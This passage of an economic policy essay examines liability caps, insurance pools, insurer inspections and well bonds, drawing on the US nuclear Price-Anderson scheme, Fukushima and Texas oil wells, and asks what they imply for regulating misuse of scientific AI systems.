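Trout also argues that without a cap, premiums for such large and uncertain risks would be prohibitive, and that frontier AI may bring benefits that justify keeping premiums affordable. But insurers limit their exposure whether or not the law caps liability. Logue (1994) points out in *Solving the Judgment-Proof Problem* that virtually all liability policies have limits, and that a policyholder without enough assets to cover a judgment above its limit is still judgment-proof. A legislature can also require insurance without capping liability, as Germany does for its reactors. A cap adds protection for the operator's shareholders and lenders, which was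 the purpose of the Price-Anderson cap in 1957.

Trout also suggests that raising the cap much above $200 billion would reduce activity without increasing care, because additional safety spending does little against very rare disasters. In the example, raising the cap above $7.5 billion has this effect, but only because there is no fourth precaution to take. Less activity might also be the right result. If a product's expected harm exceeds its benefits even after every reasonable precaution, society is better off without it, but a cap leaves the company selling it liable for only part of that harm.

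Logue ends with a thought experiment in which everyone must carry liability insurance with no limits, deductibles or exclusions. If insurers priced risk accurately, everyone would have the right incentive to limit risk, and every victim would be paid. Logue accepts that the potential costs would be enormous. In addition, if a disaster's damages exceeded the insurance industry's capital, the insurers themselves would be judgment-proof, unable to pay every claim in full.

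A government can in effect cap an operator's liability without passing a law. An operator that expects the state to rescue it or to compensate victims after a disaster has less reason to prevent one. Trout calls this charity hazard and notes that governments cannot credibly promise to let an essential industry fail.

### Sharing losses in a pool

Pooling solves the problem of a company that cannot pay, but it weakens the link between what a company does and what it owes. If n equal members share a loss, each pays 1/n of it, even the one that caused the loss.

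With 95 reactors in the Price-Anderson pool, the owner of one reactor pays about 1% of each extra dollar of damage in the shared layer and nothing above the cap. A precaution that reduced the damage from an accident at its plant from $6 billion to $5 billion would save the public $1 billion and save the owner about $10.5 million in retrospective premiums.

If ten AI operators agree to share the $10 billion loss from the earlier example equally, and all of them can pay, each has $1 billion at stake in a disaster involving its own system, the same as a judgment-proof company with $1 billion. The pool would compensate victims in full, but each member acting alone would take no precaution. The same would be true even in a pool of three, because a third of $10 billion is less than the $4 billion needed to make the $2 million option worthwhile.

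Members also pay for one another's disasters, so they would all be better off if everyone were careful.

| Behaviour of the ten members | Yearly cost to each member |
|---|---|
| All take no precaution | $10 million |
| All take the $5 million option | $6 million |
| Nine take the $5 million option and one takes none | $6.9 million for the nine, $1.9 million for the one |

A member that stops taking precautions saves $4.1 million a year and costs the other nine $8.1 million in total. The nine have good reason to inspect it, threaten it or throw it out. But each loses only $0.9 million, so none would pay for a $1 million inspection alone. They need an organisation that inspects every member and splits the cost among them.

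A mutual can be that organisation, since its members elect its board. Trout reports that scholars generally find less moral hazard in mutuals than in insurers owned by outside investors. Members know their own industry, so it is harder for any of them to hide poor practice, and peer pressure is a cheap way to enforce standards. For example, the American nuclear operators' mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants and spreads good practice. Trout describes a case in which a utility did not heed the institute's warnings. The institute shared them with the utility's board and the NRC, and two of the utility's top executives lost their jobs.

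Shared liability alone seems unlikely to create such an organisation. Congress introduced the retrospective premium in 1975, but according to Trout the operators formed no mutual or effective self-regulatory body until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Trout suggests that a premium due only after a disaster may be too remote to make competitors cooperate. The accident also frightened the public and the regulator, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the insurance arrangements.

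Monitoring also cannot make up for a cap on liability. If the ten operators' combined liability stopped at $5 billion per disaster, even a perfectly disciplined pool would choose the $2 million option, because its members would gain nothing as a group from spending another $3 million on precaution. Self-policing can at best make ten companies behave like one company that faces the whole capped loss. The members would take more precaution than that only if they had something else to lose, such as public trust or their licences.

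A pool could instead charge a careless member more, either by basing yearly contributions on inspections or by assigning the member a larger share of the loss after its own disaster. The second method runs into the original problem, because a member with $1 billion cannot pay half of a $10 billion loss.

### When someone else does the harm

The model so far treats deliberate misuse by other people like a mechanical failure, which becomes less likely as the operator spends more to prevent it. This is reasonable up to a point, because the operator does not choose the crime but can make it harder by refusing suspicious customers, checking its own staff and protecting the system from thieves.

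Fixing a faulty valve prevents the accident it would have caused, but screening out a criminal may only send him to a rival whose system gives the same answers. Suppose half the harm that the operator prevents happens anyway through other systems. The $5 million option then prevents $4.5 million of expected harm a year instead of $9 million, and is not worth its cost to society. The $2 million option prevents $2.5 million and is still worthwhile. A fully liable operator would still choose the $5 million option, because it pays only for harm done with its own system. Liability can thus lead a company to spend too much on screening, some of which only diverts criminals to its competitors. Common standards for all licensed operators would reduce this waste, but would not help if criminals could turn to an unlicensed system.

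Some precautions protect people other than those who take them. In an article published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue give the example of Lojack, a transmitter that helps the police find stolen cars. Lojack deters thieves from stealing other owners' cars too, and insurers often give a 20% discount for installing it. Among AI operators, a shared register of customers caught seeking dangerous answers might have a similar effect. An insurer covering several operators would have more reason to pay for the register than any single operator would.

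A larger difficulty is that liability insurance pays only when the operator is liable, and the law may not hold the operator liable for a criminal's acts. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish injurers who escape liability from those who cannot pay, two problems that economists had often treated as the same. Compulsory insurance addresses only the second problem, by supplying money to an operator that cannot pay. If the operator is likely to escape liability, the insurer expects to pay less and charges a lower premium.

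An operator may escape liability because the authorities never discover which system the criminal used. If they do, the claimant must still prove that the operator's conduct caused the harm, and that the connection between the two is close enough for the law to recognise. Courts have often held that another person's deliberate crime breaks this connection. They are less likely to do so when the crime is the danger the precaution was meant to prevent, as when a criminal takes explosives that someone left in an unlocked shed. A company that ignored clear signs that a customer was building a weapon would probably be in a weaker position than one the customer had deceived.

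In the example, if an operator could pay the full $10 billion but courts would hold it liable in only half of all cases, its expected payments would be the same as if $5 billion were at stake, so it would choose the $2 million option. If the chance of liability were below 40%, it would do nothing. Under a $5 billion cap with an accurate risk-based premium, even the $2 million option is worthwhile only if the chance of liability exceeds 80%. A cap and uncertain liability each reduce the amount at stake, and together they can remove the incentive.

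Shavell shows that the judgment-proof problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability, because an operator can escape liability entirely by taking the required precautions. In the example, if courts required the $5 million option, an operator would take it once its assets exceeded $6 billion, compared with $7.5 billion under strict liability. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* reaches the opposite ranking when precautions require money rather than effort, so negligence is not always better in theory.

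A more practical weakness of negligence is that the court must know which precautions to require. Suppose the whole industry takes the $2 million option and courts accept that as reasonable. An operator that matches its rivals then owes nothing for the $5 million of expected harm that remains each year, and its insurer has no reason to offer a discount for the better option. Trout argues that in practice courts tend to judge companies by industry standards, although they can demand more, as in the tugboat case. A single insurer covering the industry might resist research into better safeguards, because a higher standard would expose its other customers to claims.

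Strict liability would avoid disputes about which precautions were reasonable, but not about causation. A statute could avoid those too by making operators liable for any misuse of their systems, but it would need to deal with cases in which the system contributed very little. If an operator had to pay for every crime by a customer who had once asked its system a chemistry question, it would have little reason to distinguish dangerous answers from harmless ones, and might withdraw useful services.

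The gap between harm and liability also lets operators and insurers save money without making anyone safer. Trout gives the example of a company that destroys records of its own negligence, and cites research on cyber insurers that hire lawyers who keep damaging findings hidden. For a scientific AI operator, the obvious records to destroy would be the logs of customers' questions. Deleting them early would make it harder for victims to prove a link to the system, and for the operator to notice that a customer was working out how to build a weapon over many separate questions. A licence that relied on liability would therefore need a separate rule on keeping records.

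Insurance can also change how criminals behave. Kidnappers may demand a larger ransom if they know that a victim is insured. *Third Party Moral Hazard* (2019) argues that deductibles, shared payments and required precautions, the usual remedies for a careless policyholder, are poorly suited to this problem. This problem seems most relevant to AI if a thief steals a model and demands a ransom for it. The operator's insurance probably would not influence someone who wants to release a pathogen, because they gain nothing from it.

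### The dispute over whether insurers reduce harm

The model does not specify how well real insurers can observe their customers' precautions. Legal scholars disagree about this and about whether insurers would use what they learned to make their customers safer.

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that private insurers are sometimes better than government agencies at gathering information about risk and acting on it. An insurer has a financial motive to do this because, once it has sold a policy, it keeps the money it would have paid out for any loss it prevents. It can also attract customers by finding cheap precautions, requiring them and sharing the savings through lower premiums. Government inspectors have no such reward, and courts see only the evidence that the parties bring them.

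The condensed article for the Cato Institute describes what insurers do besides setting prices. Pollution insurers send engineers to examine landfills and advise on waste disposal. Car insurers finance an institute that crash-tests vehicles, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags. Insurers also investigate claims, and can cancel a policy if the customer lied when applying for it. The threat of cancellation could matter for an AI operator that exaggerated its security, although cancelling the policy after a disaster would leave the victims without the money it was meant to guarantee.

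Ben-Shahar and Logue see risk-based premiums as more flexible than direct regulation. A regulator must decide whether to require a precaution of everyone, while an insurer can offer a discount for it and let each customer decide whether the saving justifies the cost. The third arrangement in the example offers a discount of $2.5 million for the first set of precautions and a further $2 million for the second. An operator would therefore take the second set if it cost them $1 million, but not if it cost $3 million.

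Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that most of what insurers do to control risk only limits the moral hazard that insurance created. For example, a company might spend $5 million on safety without insurance, nothing once insured, and $2 million after its insurer offers a discount. The discount reduces the harm caused by the policy, but the public would still have been safer if the company had no insurance. Trout notes that Abraham and Schwarcz also treat deductibles as an absence of insurance rather than something insurers do to prevent losses.

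They also doubt that competing insurers will invest much in safety. An insurer that pays for research or trains a customer's staff may lose that customer the next year to a rival that has none of those expenses and charges less. *The Dark Side of Insurance* goes further and argues that insurers as a group have a long-term interest in keeping risk high, because they depend on it to stay in business, even though each insurer gains from reducing its own customers' risks. That claim is more speculative, and Trout notes that other scholars dispute it. Compulsory insurance would weaken any such interest, because companies would have to keep buying policies even after the risk had fallen.

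The two sides are partly answering different questions. Whether insurance reduces harm depends on what the company would have done without it. In the example, a risk-based policy leads the company with $1 billion to take more precaution, while a policy that ignores precaution leads the company with $8 billion to take less.

Trout proposes a two-step test. The first step is to identify what makes companies careless before they have insurance, such as too few assets, pressure from competitors, the hope of a government rescue, or overconfidence. The worse these distortions are, the more an insurer could help. The second step is to judge whether the insurer will try to reduce harm and whether it will succeed. Insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's efforts prevent more harm than the policy's moral hazard causes.

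Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has a professional interest in the conclusion, although the company did not fund the research. The article still describes conditions under which insurance fails. Insurers tend to do more for a few large customers than for many small ones, and people in the industry told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get far more attention. Specialised insurers do better than general ones, and an insurer without competitors keeps more of the benefit from its safety research. Trout concludes that insurance works best against rare catastrophes that harm people other than the insured company's customers, citing studies of oil spills and leaking waste tanks.

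On the first step, scientific AI seems to offer an insurer plenty to correct, but the second step looks much less promising for misuse. Trout's 2024 paper claims that none of the usual obstacles to prevention by insurers apply to catastrophic AI risk. The 2025 article, however, acknowledges that insurers face significant extra difficulties when losses involve crime or intentional misuse. Criminals' methods and the technology both change, so an insurer may not know which precautions will still work next year.

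How insurers set prices adds to the problem. Logue distinguishes premiums based on a customer's past losses from premiums based on how it operates. Past losses are almost useless for pricing a disaster that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening to an operator each year. Even with 100 such operators, an insurer would expect to wait ten years for a single case, and would need many more to learn which precautions had helped. It would therefore have to base premiums on operations, by inspecting security, testing the screening system and modeling how an attack might succeed.

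Such a model can undervalue or overvalue a precaution. In the example with the $5 billion cap, the $2 million option reduces the insurer's expected payments by $2.5 million a year. If the insurer gives credit for less than 80% of that reduction, the discount falls below $2 million and the operator takes no precaution. An insurer that doubted its own estimates could easily give that little credit. It might also lower the premium for a precaution that looked good in an inspection but did little to stop a determined criminal.

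## The nuclear record: claims, premiums and the value of the cap

Since 1957, nuclear insurers have priced a rare disaster with almost no past losses to guide them, so their experience is a useful check on the theory. Arceneaux and colleagues report that the insurers collected about $2.5 billion in liability premiums between 1957 and 2017. By the end of 2018, the insurers had spent about $522 million on claims, more than two-thirds of it on legal and other expenses. No claim has reached the shared layer.

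### Three Mile Island and the other claims

In March 1979, equipment failures, design problems and workers' mistakes together caused the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania to partly melt. Very little radiation escaped, and the NRC reports no detectable effect on the health of workers or the public. The accident remains the worst at an American commercial reactor.

The governor advised pregnant women and families with young children living near the plant to leave, and the insurers opened a claims office within 24 hours. Adjusters advanced evacuated families money for food, lodging and transport. They asked for any unspent money back, and the families returned several thousand dollars, according to the NRC. The insurers later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages.

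Lawsuits took much longer. In February 1985 a judge approved settlements worth $3.3 million in 19 injury cases, including almost $1.1 million for a five-year-old boy, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Three Mile Island settlements total $3.3 million*. The insurers had already settled about 250 other claims. The litigation ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident.

The insurers paid about $71 million, $42 million of it in compensation and $29 million in expenses. That was about half of the $140 million of cover then available. Cleaning up the reactor cost about $973 million over 12 years, more than nine-tenths of the two costs combined. Marsh's *5 Lessons from the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident* puts the insurance limits of the time at $200 million, which "barely scratched the surface" of the cost and left the owner under financial stress. A reactor owner therefore has a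 strong reason to avoid such on-site losses, whatever its legal liability to the public.

Three Mile Island accounts for only about a seventh of what the insurers have spent. The total covers 243 alleged incidents, some under policies that the Act does not require. Most claims came from plant workers, or from neighbours who blamed routine releases of radiation within legal limits. The Department of Energy separately paid about $65 million in the Act's first 43 years, according to the American Nuclear Society.

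Ten class actions cost the insurers about $291 million to handle. The insurers say these suits had no legal basis, apart from the claims for economic loss after Three Mile Island. Payments for Three Mile Island and a settlement that insured companies made with hundreds of claimants, over the insurers' objection, made up most of the compensation. Excluding these, the insurers spent nearly $15 on expenses for every dollar they paid to claimants. These figures come from the insurers, who have an interest in presenting the claims as weak. Another explanation for the low payouts is that victims find it very hard to prove that radiation caused a particular cancer, especially decades after exposure. Some recent claims concern exposures in the 1960s.

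Disputes over causation could make claims for AI misuse just as expensive to contest. If an AI scheme copied the Price-Anderson rule that legal costs come out of the same fund as compensation, those disputes would leave less money for victims.

### How insurers price a reactor

American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that writes all the site policies, cannot calculate premiums from past losses, so it relies on its underwriters' judgment of each reactor's type, use, size, location, containment and operating history. Size and location affect the premium most. A large reactor near a city costs more to insure because an accident there would do more damage, and the operator can do little to change the reactor's size or location once the plant is built.

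Operating history is the factor an operator can most easily improve. It includes releases of radiation, abnormal events and compliance with regulations. The underwriters compare each reactor with all the others they insure and apply a credit or a charge. According to Trout, who draws on research by John Gudgel, the pool's engineers also inspect the plants and give each one an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to the base premium.

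In 2025 the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million, or about 0.22% of the $500 million policy limit. In 2019 it was $987,000, also about 0.22% of the limit, which was then $450 million. Extra reactors on the same site get a large discount because they share one limit. In 2019 the average premium for a site with three reactors was $1.9 million.

If premiums only covered expected claims, and every claim used up the whole policy, a rate of 0.22% would mean that insurers expected one claim per site every 455 years. With 56 sites paying an average of $1.5 million each, insurers collect enough to pay out a full policy about every six years. They have never had to do so, so the premium must be well above the expected claims.

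Refunds account for part of the difference. The insurers put about 75% of each premium into a reserve, hold it for ten years, and then return what the industry's claims have not used. For premiums paid in 2008, they returned 92% of the reserve, or 70% of the whole premium. At that rate, a $1.1 million premium would cost an operator $330,000 plus ten years of lost interest, since the insurers keep the investment income.

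The refund depends on the whole industry's claims, so it gives a single operator little reason to be careful. For premiums paid in 1989, operators, including those that had caused no claims, got back only 21.5% of the reserve.

Even a large surcharge for poor safety would be a small expense for a power company. The average American reactor can generate a little over 1,000 megawatts, which earns about $1 million a day at $40 per megawatt-hour. Doubling its insurance premium for a year would cost about as much as one extra day of shutdown. An operator that fears a long NRC-ordered closure has a much stronger reason to maintain its plant than the premium gives it.

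For the shared layer, each reactor paid a flat $30,000 in 2019 towards administration and the risk that another member would default. A safer operator therefore pays less only for the site policy, which provides about 3% of the scheme's money.

### Whether safer plants pay less

Two studies offer some evidence that premiums and safety are related. Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power*, compares liability and property premiums with key measures of nuclear safety and finds a relationship. A dissertation, *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety* (2022), studies nuclear power, pollution and health-care cybersecurity, and concludes that insurance can make companies in new technologies safer. Trout adds that the Engineering Rating Factor correlates with NRC reports and with a safety index that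 the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own inspection body, usually keeps private.

Underwriters already consider an operator's regulatory record when they set the premium, so the correlation with NRC reports is weaker evidence than it seems. The correlation with INPO's index is better evidence that insurers can recognise a badly run plant. Neither correlation shows that the surcharge improved how any plant was run, because an operator with a poor rating is usually under pressure from the NRC and INPO as well.

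Premiums also provide some evidence of how well insurers judge the risk of the industry as a whole. Trout cites a 1981 study that used premiums to infer that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The Rasmussen Report, a 1975 government study, had estimated once in 20,000. In 1992 an NRC study of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. If the inference from premiums is right, private insurers recognized a risk that official experts had greatly underestimated.

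Later experience fits the insurers' figure less well. About 100 American reactors ran from 1998 to 2021, or roughly 2,300 reactor-years, without a significant accident. At a rate of one in 400 reactor-years, there should have been about six. Either the plants had become much safer, or the 1981 study was wrong to treat premiums as a measure of what insurers expected.

Premiums did not fall relative to coverage, even if the plants became safer. Total liability premiums, including those for suppliers and workers' claims, came to about 0.24% of the policy limit per reactor in 1982 and about 0.25% in 2017. Refunds grew, however, from 68% of the reserve for premiums paid in 1982 to 92% for those paid in 2008. Operators therefore benefited from the industry's better record, but only ten years later and regardless of how much each had contributed to it.

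The pool did not change its premiums or reserves after the Fukushima disaster in 2011 either, although one member company left. This makes sense because its policy then paid at most $375 million. Fukushima showed that an accident could do hundreds of times that much damage, but the pool would still have paid no more than its limit for a similar accident. The premium for a capped policy therefore contains almost no information about the size of the worst disasters.

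Despite six decades of mostly good results, insurers have also not increased the cover they offer in real terms. The original $60 million limit was worth about $546 million in 2019 dollars, compared with a limit of $450 million that year. But the pool's members have become more willing to keep the risk themselves. They retained 31% of it in 1998 and 66% in 2019, and passed the rest to other insurers.

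### Inspections by insurers and by the industry

American Nuclear Insurers inspects plants to reduce its members' risk and to collect information for pricing. Its engineers also recommend changes that would make an accident less likely or less harmful. Its *Engineering for Safety* describes these visits as a supplement to inspections by the NRC and INPO, and the engineers stay in contact with both to avoid duplicating work. Advanced reactors have no operating history, so the insurer has to judge the design itself. The broker WTW's *Evaluating risk for advanced nuclear* (2026), an interview with the insurer's director of specialty risk engineering, says this engineering review "quietly determines whether projects move forward".

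Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the operators' mutual, has more money at stake in most accidents. It is the only company that now sells the on-site property insurance the NRC requires. According to the rating agency AM Best, NEIL aims to be able to cover two full-limit losses. If it paid one claim for the required minimum of $1.06 billion and recovered the money from its members, they would pay about $11 million for each reactor in the country. Three Mile Island showed that such a claim can follow an accident that does little harm to the public.

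NEIL also carried 27% of the risk under the pool's liability policies in 2019, or up to $122 million per site. The operators were therefore paying, through their mutual, for part of one another's primary layer as well as the shared layer. The pool in turn reinsures some of NEIL's property risk, as American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance* explains, so each insurer has a financial stake in the accidents the other covers.

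This arrangement gives NEIL a good reason to require its members to join INPO. INPO's pressure on the executives of a weak plant is probably more effective than a surcharge of a few hundred thousand dollars. The insurers may contribute to safety mainly by supporting inspections rather than through the premiums they charge.

An insurer of scientific AI would start with much less evidence than a nuclear underwriter, who can use decades of NRC findings and INPO's assessments of the same plants. It would have to gather most of its own evidence on how well an operator screens customers or protects its model from theft. Until someone other than the insurer inspects AI operators regularly, their insurance premiums are likely to be an even weaker indicator of safety than those of reactors.

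### What the cap is worth

Critics regard the cap as an implicit subsidy, because without it operators would have to pay for the risk of greater damage or stop creating it. A Cato Institute article (2002) puts the value of the nuclear industry's subsidies over the decades, including the Price-Anderson Act, at tens or perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. That range covers all forms of support, not just the cap. What to count as part of the subsidy is also disputed. Horst's dissertation, in *The Economics of Nuclear Power*, aims to correct earlier work on the subsidy's definition and effects as well as its size.

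The simplest way to value the cap is to multiply the yearly chance of an accident by the damage above the cap. Arceneaux and colleagues provide some of the figures, taken from the licence renewal applications of five plants with eight reactors in total. For each reactor, the applications estimate the off-site economic cost of the most expensive accident and its likelihood. The costs range from $6 billion at Nine Mile Point 1, a rural reactor, to $57 billion at Fermi 2, an urban one. For four of the eight reactors, the damage would be below the $13.4 billion cap that applied in 2020, so the cap would save their operators nothing.

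The first two rows of the table apply the method to two of the other reactors. The third and fourth rows consider an accident as costly as Fukushima, whose damages Arceneaux and colleagues put at more than $200 billion. The third row uses the NRC's estimate that core damage will happen somewhere in the country about once in 200 years, or once in 18,800 years for each of 94 reactors. The fourth uses the rate of once in 400 years that the 1981 study inferred from premiums. Both assume that one in ten of these accidents would release enough radiation to do that much damage, in line with the NRC's goal that containment in new designs should fail in fewer than a tenth of such accidents.

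| Basis of the estimate | Yearly chance per reactor | Damage | Expected damage above the cap, per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence application, Indian Point 2 | 1 in 1.5 million | $42 billion | $19,000 |
| Licence application, Fermi 2 | 1 in 139,000 | $57 billion | $312,000 |
| NRC accident rate, damage as at Fukushima | 1 in 188,000 | $200 billion | $1.0 million |
| Rate inferred from premiums in 1981, damage as at Fukushima | 1 in 4,000 | $200 billion | $47 million |

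The highest result is about 2,500 times the lowest. Spread over a year's output from an average reactor, the highest would add about half a cent to the cost of a kilowatt-hour, and the third estimate about a hundredth of a cent. The cap could therefore be a large subsidy or a trivial one, depending on accident rates that nobody can observe directly.

All four figures have weaknesses. The total from the licence applications is probably too low, because the table includes only the most expensive accident at each reactor and leaves out others that might exceed the cap. The Fukushima figure includes replacement electricity and damage to reputation, which an American court might not award. If the damage is $90 billion instead, the last two results fall to about $0.4 million and $19 million. The accident rate in the fourth row is also hard to reconcile with the industry's record since 1979.

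The cap saves an operator less than the expected damage above it, because an operator can lose no more than its assets. Suppose an operator has $10 billion in assets and the cap is abolished. A $200 billion accident would bankrupt it, and the victims would still bear most of the damage above the cap. At the accident rate in the third row, losing the $10 billion would have an expected cost of only about $53,000 a year, compared with $1.0 million of expected damage above the cap. Abolishing the cap would therefore restore only about a twentieth of the missing incentive, unless Congress also required much more insurance.

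AI misuse has no equivalent of the plant-by-plant studies in the licence applications. An estimate of a cap's value to an AI operator would probably have an even wider range, so lawmakers who granted a cap would not know how much they were giving away.

### Fukushima and countries without a cap

The Congressional Research Service assumes that American operators would owe three sets of premiums after a disaster like Fukushima. Those premiums would cover about half of the $90 billion of damage to the public. If the NRC or a court treated the disaster as one accident, operators would owe only one set, which would cover less than a fifth of the damage.

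The NRC does not expect an American accident on the scale of Fukushima. It has ordered safety improvements since 2011, and none of the licence applications that Arceneaux and colleagues examined contains a damage estimate above $57 billion. However, 19 of the 31 American boiling-water reactors operating when they wrote had the same reactor and containment designs as the Fukushima units. Arceneaux and colleagues also accept that the worst accidents could cost more than the Act provides.

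The owner of the Fukushima plant, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had unlimited liability but needed only ¥120 billion of financial security. Two months after the accident, it accepted government help on conditions that included paying compensation without limit, cutting costs and cooperating with an investigation of its management. A new state-backed institution raised the money from Japan's nuclear power companies and from ¥5 trillion (about $60 billion) in government bonds, more than 40 times the required security.

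Japan thus ended up with a shared industry fund and public money, much like the American scheme, but had to arrange them after the disaster. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, observes that private insurance for catastrophes such as nuclear accidents often needs state backing. Tran also questions whether governments should provide such backing for private AI companies whose products, unlike vaccines and renewable energy, do not clearly provide a public good.

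Unlimited liability did not give TEPCO enough reason to prepare for the tsunami. One explanation is that the company could not have paid for the damage and may have expected the government to step in. Another is that it underestimated the danger, which even a company with unlimited assets might have done. Regulation was also weak. A 2013 NRC study found that Japanese rules had no apparent guidance on tsunamis and did not require operators to consider a complete loss of power.

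A single disaster in a country without a cap is poor evidence that caps are harmless. Germany also has unlimited liability, along with a system of shared funding similar to the American one, and it has had no comparable accident. France has had none either, and its cap is only €700 million. China has the fastest-growing fleet of reactors, but its liability rules provide only $48 million from private sources. These countries differ in so many other ways, including their reactors, regulators and exposure to earthquakes, that comparing their accident records provides almost no evidence about the effect of a cap.

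### Liability rules and the safety record

A better test would compare the same reactors before and after a change in liability. The most promising year is 1988, when Congress raised the maximum retrospective premium from $5 million to $63 million per reactor. But that same year the NRC began asking every operator to look for its plant's vulnerabilities to severe accidents, so either change could have caused any later improvement in safety. The higher premium also applied to every large reactor, so no comparable group kept the old one.

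Share prices could show how much investors expected the 1988 change to cost, but not whether operators became more careful. Even the expected cost would be hard to detect. On the NRC's present estimates, with one core-damage accident in ten causing a large release, the shared layer would have to pay about once in 2,000 years. At that frequency, an extra $58 million has an expected cost of $29,000 a year for each reactor. Investors might have assumed a much higher accident rate in 1988, but the effect on share prices would still be hard to separate from that of other news about a large power company.

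The long run without another serious accident is also weaker evidence than it seems. American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island. If the true chance of a serious accident were 1 in 1,500 per reactor-year, the probability of seeing none in that time would still be 5%. With 95 reactors, that rate would mean one such accident about every 16 years. The record makes a higher rate unlikely, but it is consistent with either one serious accident every few decades or one every few thousand years across the industry.

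Near misses provide more information because there are more of them. The NRC studies precursors, which are events at a plant that made core damage more likely but did not cause it. Over the ten years to 2020, the number fell in six of the eight categories it tracks and was flat in the other two. In 2019 its inspectors recorded 422 problems, and more than 99% of them had very low significance for safety or security.

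These figures are reasonable evidence that American plants became safer during that decade. The liability rules are unlikely to explain the change, because the retrospective premium rose only with inflation. New safety requirements after Fukushima, pressure from INPO and the closure of some plants are more plausible causes. The existing rules may still have made operators more careful, but nobody has observed the same industry without them to compare.

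A licensing body for scientific AI could collect similar data from the beginning by requiring operators to report attempted thefts of their models, dangerous answers that got past their filters, and customers they had to remove. Insurers could then compare operators before any of them caused a disaster.

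## Tests of bonds, insurance mandates and damage caps in other industries

Reactor accidents are too rare for researchers to tell whether a liability rule makes operators more careful. Oil wells, fuel tanks, cars and hospitals cause harm often enough for researchers to measure it before and after a rule changes, and some studies also have a comparison group. None of the studies covers harm that a customer causes on purpose, so their relevance to scientific AI depends on why each rule worked.

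### Bonds for oil and gas wells in Texas

Oil and gas producers must plug a well at the end of its life because an open well can leak methane and contaminate groundwater. If the producer goes bankrupt first, the state is left to plug the orphan well. In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every producer to post a bond or similar security. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the law to measure what happens when companies find it harder to escape their liabilities through bankruptcy. The price of coverage depended on each driller's finances and safety history, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), so companies with few assets and poor safety records faced the highest prices.

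Producers had to comply when they renewed their annual licences, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, and producers could not change them. Boomhower could therefore compare companies that had already posted bonds with similar companies that had not, in the same month and at the same oil price.

Many small producers left the industry. The table shows the share that left in the year before the requirement and in the year it took effect, using figures from Boomhower's online appendix.

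| Size of producer | Year before | Year of the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

The smallest fifth of these companies each earned less than about $27,000 a year, and four-fifths of all producers earned less than about $1 million. Output from those four-fifths fell by about 5% when they came under the requirement. Larger companies with better environmental records took over most of the lost production.

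Pollution also fell. Among producers leaving the industry, orphan wells per lease fell by 65% overall and by 76% among the smallest four-fifths. Violations of water-protection rules fell by 25% overall and by 33% among the smaller companies. Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well) per active drilling rig fell by 69%.

Boomhower estimates that an orphan well causes about $120,000 of damage, nearly all of it from the risk to groundwater, but warns that the figure depends on strong assumptions. New orphan wells fell from about 16 a month to about 3, so by that estimate the law prevented roughly $19 million of damage a year.

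The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on which companies left, because it comes mainly from comparing Texas before and after the law, and something else that changed in 2001 or 2002 could have contributed to the fall. Boomhower checked the state's other new oil and gas rules from those years and found them mostly procedural. Violations by large producers hardly changed, which is consistent with the bonds having caused the fall among small producers. Comparing Texas with Louisiana gives a similar result for orphan wells but a smaller fall in blowouts (51%, with a margin of error from about 5% to nearly 100%).

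The required bonds were modest. A Texas producer could cover up to ten wells with a $25,000 bond and any number of wells with a $250,000 bond. Much of the improvement may have come from sureties turning away the weakest companies, and less from changes in how the others operated. Some of the companies that left may have been worth keeping, since arranging a bond can cost more than the damage a small company is likely to cause.

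A bond requirement for scientific AI would probably also exclude companies with few assets. Excluding them would help less if the richest companies had the most dangerous systems.

### How bonds lose their value

The Texas legislature has not changed its bond amounts since 1991. By April 2026 the state had more than 12,000 orphan wells, 37% more than a year earlier, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow*. The bond for a single well is $2 per foot of depth, but the state regulator estimated in 2024 that plugging cost about $16 per foot on average and $46 in one part of West Texas. A company with 99 wells needs only $50,000 in bonds, or about $505 a well, although plugging each one costs $20,000 to $40,000. The article relies heavily on a group that campaigns for higher bonds, but the bond amounts are set by public law.

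Other governments have also set bonds too low. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* compared 13 states and found that bonds in 11 of them would not cover the average cost of plugging an orphan well. GAO found that the average bond on federal land fell from $2,207 a well in 2008 to $2,122 in 2018. Over 21 months, the responsible agency identified 89 more wells that it would have to clean up because the operators' bonds were too small.

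Price-Anderson avoids part of this problem by adjusting the retrospective premium for inflation. This adjustment would not be enough for AI, because the harm a system could do may grow much faster than prices. A licensing body would need the power to raise the required cover whenever a more capable system came into use.

A company can also sell its liabilities to a buyer who will never pay them. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, studied hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas between 1992 and 2023. About 8% of wells change operators in a typical year, and the least valuable ones tend to go to smaller companies, according to the NBER's summary, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). Five years after a sale, a well that had stopped producing was 5 percentage points less likely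 to have been plugged than one that had stayed with its owner, and wells that ended up with small companies were the least likely to have been plugged.

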